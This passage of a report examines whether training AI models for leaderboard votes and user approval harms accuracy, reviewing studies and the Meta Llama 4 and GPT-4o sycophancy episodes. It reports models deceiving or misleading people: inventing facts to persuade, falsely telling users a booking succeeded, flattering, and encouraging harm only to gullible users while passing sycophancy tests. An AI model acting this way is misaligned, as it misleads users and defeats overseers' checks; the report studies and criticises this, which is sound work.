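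"Disinformation" here means any number that was not in the source material. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the figure in the article was "at least 78". A correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere would also count as disinformation, but a false statement without a number would not.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. They measured five kinds of bad behaviour, including populist language and encouragement of unsafe acts, in two models, each trained in two ways. Of these 20 measurements, 18 rose with the first audience and 13 with the second. Sales misrepresentation and populism rose every time, but election disinformation did not change on average.

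In a test with 38 real people and 49 products, participants also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is close to the 55.9% among simulated customers, which is good evidence that the simulation reflected some of people's real preferences. The result is less certain than if the 925 judgments were independent, because each person judged many pitches and each pitch was judged by many people.

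The human test does not show that people preferred false claims. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches, so perhaps one of the 49 contained a misrepresentation. In the test with simulated customers, training on winners and comments added misrepresentation to about 0.3% of Llama's pitches. Even if each of those pitches had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps livelier wording or a better choice of features to mention. For Qwen's social media posts, invented numbers could explain at most 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain.

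In these experiments, false claims were mostly a by-product of learning to please the audience. A developer could probably have removed them and kept most of the appeal. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from training for approval, because El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Training a third set of models on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much came from training itself.

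### Harder training for persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models played the prosecutor in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror. The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the score depended only on how far the juror moved towards conviction.

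In the hardest version, the juror began with a 10% chance of convicting. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised this by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points after 100 training steps, but the number of claims it invented per case also rose, from about one to more than six. Models trained only on these trials also made up more facts when they tried to sell a house or give nutrition advice.

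Wei and colleagues found that logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so the models could score well without lying. However, the scoring rewarded honest and dishonest methods equally. Trained models also became worse at recognising claims they had made up, so some of the extra falsehoods were probably mistakes.

The best remedy combined telling the model which methods were acceptable, training it on a few honest examples, and deducting points for dishonesty. Teaching it to spot invented claims did not reliably help by itself.

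Wei and colleagues trained their models more intensively than El and Zou, who made one pass through a set of winning messages. This may explain much of the difference in results. The evaluator also saw no rival answer. On Arena, a rival answer appears beside the false one and may expose it, as competing newspapers do in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model.

Other experiments had mixed results on how easily deception appears. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that AI negotiators trained only to get a good deal became more deceptive, mostly through the offers they made, while their language stayed bland. But in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards business goals raised the rate of deception by only two percentage points, which could be due to chance. The training may have been too short or too light to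 show an effect.

### Judges who cannot check the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing Arena itself in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a chatbot to score well with a reward model, which stands in for human judges. One of the paper's experiments used a reward model trained on Arena votes.

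The chatbot answered a question about a long text by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Wen and colleagues then gave 35 experienced readers the text and three minutes to judge each answer. The readers earned twice as much for a correct judgement, so they had reason to be careful.

After the chatbot was trained on the Arena-based reward, the readers approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. They accepted 70% of its wrong answers, up from 47%. Its invented evidence had become more believable and its arguments more consistent. In a separate experiment that rewarded code for passing two simple tests, student programmers accepted 48% of faulty programs, up from 30%.

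Many researchers cited these results as evidence that ordinary training on human preferences teaches models to mislead. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them to fewer than 500 before giving them to the chatbot. In about 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the text. The chatbot therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but it could still earn a high score with a persuasive argument.

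Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena-based experiment with the full text, a newer Llama model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text accounted for most of the improvement. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with human readers.

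In a reply published with the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen's team argued that the conditions were realistic because smaller companies also shorten texts to save computing power and human judges rarely have time to read every source. Lack of time also affects many Arena votes, but it does not justify withholding the text from the chatbot, which had to answer questions about it.

The original experiment still shows that a trained model can fool real people who have the source in front of them, but it is weak evidence that this normally happens when developers train on votes. The rerun suggests that training for the same kind of approval can make a model more accurate if both the model and its judge have the facts. This fits the earlier toy example, in which a developer puts effort into accuracy only if voters notice accuracy often enough.

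### Feedback from users

A company can use a thumbs-up button even more easily than a vote between two answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated thumbs-up ratings from users who wanted therapy, political discussion, advice or help with a booking.

In the booking task, the system failed but the user could not see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In the therapy task, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else, and standard tests for sycophancy showed no change.

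Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. When the researchers removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying about its success but began discouraging people from booking at all. For example, it might tell a user asking about a flight to New York that the weather was bad.

Williams and colleagues designed some of the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such users but not how common they are in reality. As with flattery, the risk is greater in a chatbot that remembers its users than in Arena's short battles.

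*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) later used real users' reactions, training a reward model to predict which answers would receive a "Love Reaction". Across ten past updates to the chatbot, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the reactions people gave. However, the developers warned that this score, used alone, would mainly favour a positive tone, so they combined it with checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety. The warning was reasonable, since OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that year for being too sycophantic.

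### Training for warmth

A model may become less accurate even if nobody rewards it for false statements. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal language. They told it to keep the facts the same and checked a sample of 50. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers.

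The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models had been wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test.

The average gap between the warm and original models was 7.4 points for plain questions, 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down suggested that the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathised and agreed.

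Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' extra errors. Length does not explain them either, because the warm models gave shorter answers but the gap in error rates was still 7 points after adjusting for length. Most warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could miss the problem.

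This is the best evidence in these experiments that changing style can damage substance. People often soften or avoid unwelcome facts when they want to be kind, and a model that learns their tone may learn this habit too. However, the study did not use votes, and a company competing for them would run this risk only if it responded by making its model warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects when they only instructed a model to be warm. They suggest that examples of warm but honest disagreement might prevent the harm.

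### How the experiments differ from a leaderboard

| Setting | Who approves | What training rewards | Other rewards for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Simulated audiences | Messages that most of the audience chose | None |
| Wei and colleagues, first experiment | A simulated juror | Change in the juror's belief | None |
| Wen and colleagues, Arena-based experiment | A reward model trained on real votes | Predicted approval | None |
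| Williams and colleagues, main experiment | Simulated users | Thumbs-up ratings | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Nobody | Imitation of warm answers | None, though the rewriting was meant to keep the facts |
| *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | Real users, through a reward model | Predicted reactions | Checks on factuality |
| Arena | Real users | Nothing directly, because developers decide how to respond | Whatever else developers train for |

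A public ranking puts less direct pressure on a model than any of these training methods. It affects the model only if the developer changes the model to improve its rank, and the developer may do that by making answers more accurate. The difference largely disappears if the developer trains on the votes themselves.

Real audiences could reduce or increase the harm. They know things that are not in the prompt and can penalise answers that invent facts, which El and Zou accept might reduce the problem. But the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study often missed even absurd errors, so a real audience would not guarantee accuracy.

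The experiments also leave out most of what commercial developers do. A company that trains its model on votes will usually also train it on examples of honest behaviour and on mathematics and code with checkable answers. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that such measures can remove much of the harm, but Williams and colleagues' results suggest that some of it may survive in a form that is harder to detect. A commercial chatbot is therefore probably closer to the one in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* than to El and Zou's sales models, but companies rarely disclose how much weight they give to approval.

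## What AI companies did to win votes and approval

In April 2025, two AI companies changed their models in ways that won votes or approval, and both drew public criticism. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and entered it on Arena, but released a different version to the public. OpenAI added users' ratings to the training of ChatGPT, then withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people. An audit of Arena from the same month found that several large companies had tested many unreleased models there, which improved their chances of a high rank.

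### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick and a smaller model, Scout, on a Saturday in early April. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, gave a score of 1417 on Arena for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers then noticed in the small print of Meta's documentation that the version on Arena was not the one people could download. Meta had "optimized" it "for conversationality". Willison, who had been impressed by the second place, told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

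Arena published the questions, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, added the released version to the site and promised to update its rules. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules.

By 12 April the released version was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). This doesn't mean it was a bad model, since Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many capability tests. Arena ranked more models, so these two results are roughly consistent, while the experimental version's second place is out of line with both.

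In the published battles, the experimental version wrote longer answers than its rivals, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. A reviewer who read them for Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* was baffled that voters kept preferring answers that were "often incorrect and overly verbose". This is one writer's impression, without a count of the errors, so it doesn't show how often voters chose a wrong answer over a right one.

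Length and formatting explain only part of the experimental version's success. When The Decoder switched on style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, still far above the released version. Much of the remaining gap must come from something that style control did not measure. Tone is a likely candidate, since Arena's separate adjustment for emojis and sentiment also lowered the model's standing. But the experimental version may have given better answers too, and nobody outside Meta could run the same accuracy tests on both versions. Ranks can also exaggerate the gap, because many models in the middle of the table have nearly the same score.

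A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one happened to do well on Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on the questions used in standard tests. He said the uneven quality users reported came from services that had not yet set the model up properly.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun had had almost nothing to do with the language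 models since the first Llama and was leaving after disagreements with the company, so he was neither a direct witness nor neutral. But Meta's own small print supports his main point. His account is also compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can enter a different model for each test without training any of them on the answers.

Meta clearly responded to the leaderboard, but its response did little direct harm to the accuracy of the model people used. Like a station's special programmes for the sweeps, the experimental model misrepresented the ordinary product, which could mislead people who chose a model by its rank. The contest for votes would have affected ordinary users more if Meta had released the chatty version, or had neglected the released model while working on the chatty one. There is no evidence on whether such neglect occurred.

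### Private tests

Meta had tried many other versions first. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several sets of Arena data covering two million battles and 243 public models between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the team worked for Cohere, an AI company that had an interest in the findings because it enters its own models on Arena.

The researchers sampled battles from January to March 2025 and identified which companies had made the unnamed models. Meta tested 27 private versions in March alone, and Google tested 10 over the three months. Meta had 43 in total, including those on Arena's leaderboard for models that interpret images. Academic laboratories had none. A company could keep these results private and publish only the score of the version it liked best. Willison thought this looked like "a classic example of gaming a leaderboard".

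Singh and colleagues suspect the practice began before the period their sample covers. On 14 November 2024, an experimental Google model took first place on Arena. An OpenAI model took it on 20 November, and a new Google model took it back the next day. Companies rarely develop a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several at once.

Testing many versions can raise the published score through luck. With 3,000 votes, a model's score is typically about 6 points above or below its true value. If a company tests 50 identical copies and publishes the highest score, that score will be about 14 points too high on average, or 2.25 times the typical error. In its reply to the audit, Arena estimated a similar gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

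The excess due to luck shrinks as new people vote. If the score combines another 3,000 votes with the old ones, the average excess falls from 11 points to 5.5. By 30,000 votes it is about 1 point. Arena is therefore right that this effect is temporary, but a high rank is worth most to a company in the days after a launch.

A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested a much larger gain, which they put at about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen how much the simulated scores varied, and that this choice determined the result. The objection is sound, because a gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, several times what chance alone would produce after 3,000 votes.

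But the versions a company tests differ from one another, and any real difference in their appeal to voters will last. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 15 points, and chance adds an error of 6. The version with the highest measured score will then be about 32 points above the average version. Around 28 of those points are real and will remain however many new votes are cast. That is nearly the whole gap between first and twelfth place on Arena in November 2026.

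Arena considers this kind of selection good because it helps companies find their best models. Whether it does depends on how the versions differ. Votes may favour more accurate versions if voters notice the difference, but among equally accurate versions that differ in warmth, votes will favour the most charming. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions or compare their accuracy, so the audit shows that Meta had plenty of opportunity to select for style, but not what it selected for.

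In a small test on Arena itself, the researchers also entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so the result was consistent with equal quality. That is correct, since identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time with margins this wide, but the difference still put one copy several places above the other. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, so one version probably appealed more to voters.

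The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues wrote that only a few favoured companies knew they could test several versions. Arena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any company could take part if there was capacity. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for xAI or OpenAI. But Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies could test multiple versions, which suggests that the old one was unclear. Arena's claim that it had always published results only for publicly available models is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick.

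Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly. If a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena also planned to label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. New votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but they don't stop a company from choosing the version with the most lasting appeal to voters. The audit had called for stricter rules, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Arena's reply included no plans for either.

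### Who gets Arena's data

A company whose models appear in more battles sees more of what people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, together received 29.7%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that the biggest companies tend to have several of them.

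Arena also disputed the audit's figures for open models. It said they made up 40.9% of battles, and that the audit's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama. But the audit gives two figures, 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, whose makers also share what is needed to build them. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. The dispute is mostly about which models count as open, and doesn't affect the finding that two companies received about 40% of the data.

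The amount of data a company gets from Arena also depends on who hosts its models. A company that runs its own models sees every question users send them, while one that relies on another firm to host its models could request only 20% of the data from their battles, including the votes. Private tests provide data too. When Cohere ran three versions instead of one, the share of questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

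Old questions help a company predict some of the questions its models will face later, because people repeat them. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% when small changes in wording are allowed.

To find out how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each had the same amount of training but a different share of Arena data. The other examples came from Cohere's own collection, which included mathematics, code and following instructions. The researchers tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

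| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain that would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale. Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so it did not measure a gain on Arena itself. The objection matters here because AI judges are known to have their own style biases. But results on the test used, ArenaHard, have closely matched Arena rankings in the past, and even a tenth of this gain would be valuable near the top of the leaderboard.

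Singh and colleagues describe the result as overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of the skills it is meant to measure. But ArenaHard contains real problems that users wanted solved, so a model that improved on them may have learned something useful, such as how to answer a programming question in full. It may also have learned the style that GPT-4o rates highly. Nobody checked the answers for errors, so both explanations remain possible.

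The model's knowledge scores fell by 2.1 points with 30% Arena data but by only 0.6 points with 70%. This suggests that training on Arena data does not necessarily make a model less accurate, because steady damage should have been worse with the larger share. Multiple-choice questions could still miss other problems, including a greater tendency to invent details in long answers.

### Entering the same model twice

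A company can gain from extra entries even if it tests nothing in private. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that publicly enter several copies of one model and want at least one to come first. Each copy receives its own set of votes and so has its own chance of getting lucky, which the paper calls a lottery ticket effect.

Suppose two companies each enter one equally good model, so each company has a 50% chance of coming first. If one company enters a second copy of its model, it owns two of the three entries, and its chance rises to two thirds even though neither the models nor the voters have changed.

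An extra copy also changes the competition, since every other model now has to face it. This could help or hurt the company, but Hays and colleagues prove that the effect is small when there are many votes for each pair of models. Copying helps when a model has a real but uncertain chance of winning, not when it is certain to win or lose. At the time of the paper, Arena's top model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, so many companies had a model that copying could help. A company can also aim for first place among cheap or open-weight models, which weaker models could win.

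They propose making each company rank its own models in advance. If the votes disagree with the company's order, all the models concerned receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model, A and B, and ranks A higher. If A scores 1,500 and B gets lucky with 1,512, both receive 1,500. If A scores 1,512 and B scores 1,500, both keep their scores. Either way, the company's best score is the one A earned, so entering B doesn't improve its chance of winning.

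This would also make the ranking more accurate if companies know which of their models are better, but it would not reduce the reward for style. A company that correctly ranked its chattiest version first would keep all the points it had gained from chattiness. Hays and colleagues deliberately favour Arena by assuming throughout that all voters judge by the same underlying quality, and they show that companies can exploit the ranking even then.

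People can also distort vote leaderboards by voting dishonestly, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking*.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's problem with sycophancy in April 2025 came from the ratings people gave inside ChatGPT, and neither of the company's two accounts mentions a public leaderboard. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's accounts, explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The balance between these signals shapes how the model behaves.

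The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI reasonably argued that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

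Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour, with good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of everyone else. The group seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that several candidate versions had reached A/B testing. Users preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to return to it the next day, according to four employees.

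According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave its good numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

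The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. People soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, it replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The change went beyond tone. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that too much emphasis on short-term feedback had led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Neither account gives a figure for factual errors, so it is unclear how much less accurate the model became. They also don't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI wrote only that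 user feedback had probably amplified it, while the Times reported that staff had traced it to giving too much weight to well-liked conversations.

There are at least two possible explanations for why test users liked a model that caused such an outcry. An A/B test averages everyone's reactions, so if most people enjoyed the praise a little and a minority found it absurd, the average would look good until the minority started posting examples. Users may also have found the flattery pleasant in one answer but tiresome after a weekend. In its first account, OpenAI said it had overlooked how people's experience of ChatGPT changes over time, which favours the second explanation.

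The quick withdrawal supports the economic argument that reputation can protect quality. Unlike Arena voters, these users knew which product had flattered them, and they could embarrass its maker in public. But this worked only because the flattery was so obvious. The restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones.

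The less obvious problem lasted longer and may have been more serious. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though not all involved the April update. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how far ChatGPT caused such crises and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behaviour problems, including invented facts, as reasons to delay a release even when users liked the model. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is closer to what people want from advice but takes longer to measure than clicks.

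### Targets for rank and daily use

The April update was about product feedback, but OpenAI had used similar feedback before to do well on Arena, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which one they preferred. OpenAI then trained GPT-4o on a distillation of those choices, which staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

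People who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that early versions trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. When OpenAI placed one on Arena anonymously, it did far better than expected. GPT-4o reached first place with record scores after its release in May 2024. The result encouraged engineers to keep using the method in later updates, although some staff warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

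This account is the clearest evidence that a company can raise its Arena score without a matching gain in measured ability. It comes from unnamed employees, and the Journal gives no scores for the internal tests. The early versions may also have improved in ways those tests missed, such as writing a better email. Scores on science and reasoning reportedly stayed flat, so the account doesn't show that the method made the model less accurate.

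OpenAI also set explicit targets. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, wrote to all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that its newer, safer model was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the message linked to a memo that set goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on Arena the following month. Altman then declared a "code red" in a memo, telling staff to pause side projects and improve ChatGPT. He named better use of "user signals" as the top priority and wrote, as an example, that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". He also wanted more personalisation, which lets the chatbot draw on past conversations and match a user's tone.

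Aiming for more daily users does not necessarily reward flattery, since people may come back because the answers are right. OpenAI says it pays attention to whether users return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But the HH version also did well on this measure, which weakens that reasoning. By late 2025 OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced feedback against expert review and safety tests. These safeguards may work, but the company has not published how much weight it gives each of these signals.

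OpenAI accepted some loss of approval when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had made the model "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and reduced its use of emojis. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems. But many users found it cold, and Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. By late November customers could also choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT.

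GPT-4o still had loyal users the following year. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to retire it on 13 February, despite protests from people who disliked its successor's colder manner. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day. That share is a poor measure of how many people liked its style, because most users did not pay for ChatGPT and so had lost access to GPT-4o months earlier.

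## Leaderboard rank compared with measured accuracy

The evidence is mixed on whether AI models that win more votes are less accurate than their rivals. The model ranked first on Arena also has the best score on one independent test of factual knowledge. But Arena's own fact-checks found only a weak link between votes and accuracy, and three large companies have released models that rank higher than their predecessors but make a larger share of false claims.

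### The text ranking in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models held the top three places on Arena's text leaderboard. Carbon had 1,527 points, Argon 1,520 and Neon 1,512. Meta's Muse Wonder tied with Neon, and Anthropic's Claude models took the next six places, with scores from 1,507 to 1,501. OpenAI had no model in the top 15, the lowest of which scored 1,493.

The order can change within weeks. In early September, Anthropic had seven of the top ten places, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site. Claude Fable 5 was then first with 1,507 points and a margin of error of 5 points. Claude Fable 5.1, which had just joined with 2,906 votes, had a margin of 11 points. Gaps of a few points near the top can therefore easily be due to chance.

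Models with nearly equal scores in chat votes can perform very differently on real tasks. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) scores AI agents on real programming sessions, based on signs such as whether they completed the task and whether users complained. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth in text votes, one point behind the older Claude Opus 4.6, but it led the coding ranking by 107 points. Gemini 4 Carbon was seventh in the coding ranking. Fable 5.2's lead may come partly from the extra time and money spent on each task, since its median task took an hour and cost $33, compared with 17 minutes and about $2 for Carbon.

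### Difficult factual questions

The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult questions about subjects such as law, health and software, and lets them decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports two main measures of reliability:

```
net score = % correct − % incorrect
hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + declined)
```

The second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model that gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30, has a net score of 50 and a hallucination rate of 25%.

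Around the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The table, compiled for this report, compares three models that appear with the same settings in both this test and Arena's text ranking. Some of the percentages are approximate because they were calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Arena place and score | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate |
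|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st, 1,527 | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd, 1,520 | 48% at most | 2–4% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9th, 1,502 | 68% | 22% | 70% |

The two models with the most votes also had the lowest hallucination rates of the models tested. This is evidence against the idea that a model has to make up answers to win votes. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gave about four times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

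The vote leader also did well a year earlier, in November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led Arena's text leaderboard, according to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, and it also led the first version of the knowledge test. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 for the model, with only four of 40 models above zero. Carbon's 54 is a large improvement, especially because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

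But a good score on the test doesn't guarantee a high Arena rank. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the test with 44 in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, but was outside Arena's top 15 in November. Arena runs the model at a different effort setting, so the comparison is not exact.

Three matched models are far too few to estimate a correlation, and all three are near the top of both lists. The test's questions also differ from ordinary requests, such as planning a holiday or writing a difficult letter, where a chatbot has few chances to decline and many to add a wrong detail.

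### Fact-checks of Arena's own battles

Arena has measured accuracy in the conversations people vote on. In July 2026 Arena reported on more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles. Its system works in four steps:

1. It picks battles at random and splits each answer into separate claims.
2. It keeps only the claims that someone could check on the web, so "the president is 82" stays and "the president is doing a good job" goes.
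3. AI search agents look up each claim and estimate the probability that it is true.
4. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false.

About 87% of the claims were true. Answers contained five checkable claims on average, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers. On Arena's separate leaderboard for models that search the web, 89% of claims were true, but answers contained nearly ten claims each. That is about one false claim per answer, so the models that searched the web did not make fewer errors per answer.

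Arena reported a "weak positive correlation" between votes and factual accuracy but gave no figure, and it described the two as largely independent. Most of the models with the highest vote scores fell in the ranking when Arena gave more weight to facts. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceX's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell heavily. This ranking predates Gemini 4, so it doesn't contradict Carbon's good result on the knowledge test.

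A weak correlation across so many models is more informative than the three-model comparison, and it suggests that votes are a poor guide to which model states facts correctly. It doesn't show that voters prefer errors. Voters also judge whether an answer is useful, well written and relevant, so an accurate but dull answer may deserve to lose.

Arena's fact-checks compare the average accuracy of each answer's claims, which can favour long answers. If one answer makes 20 claims, two of them false, and another makes five, one of them false, the first wins by 90% to 80% despite containing twice as many errors. The search agents can also be wrong, though Arena adjusted their estimates using a set of already verified claims.

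Arena now offers a ranking that combines votes and fact-checks, with a default weight of 25% for facts. Suppose model A wins 55% of votes against model B but only 45% of factual comparisons. The combined win rate is

```
0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 45% = 52.5%
```

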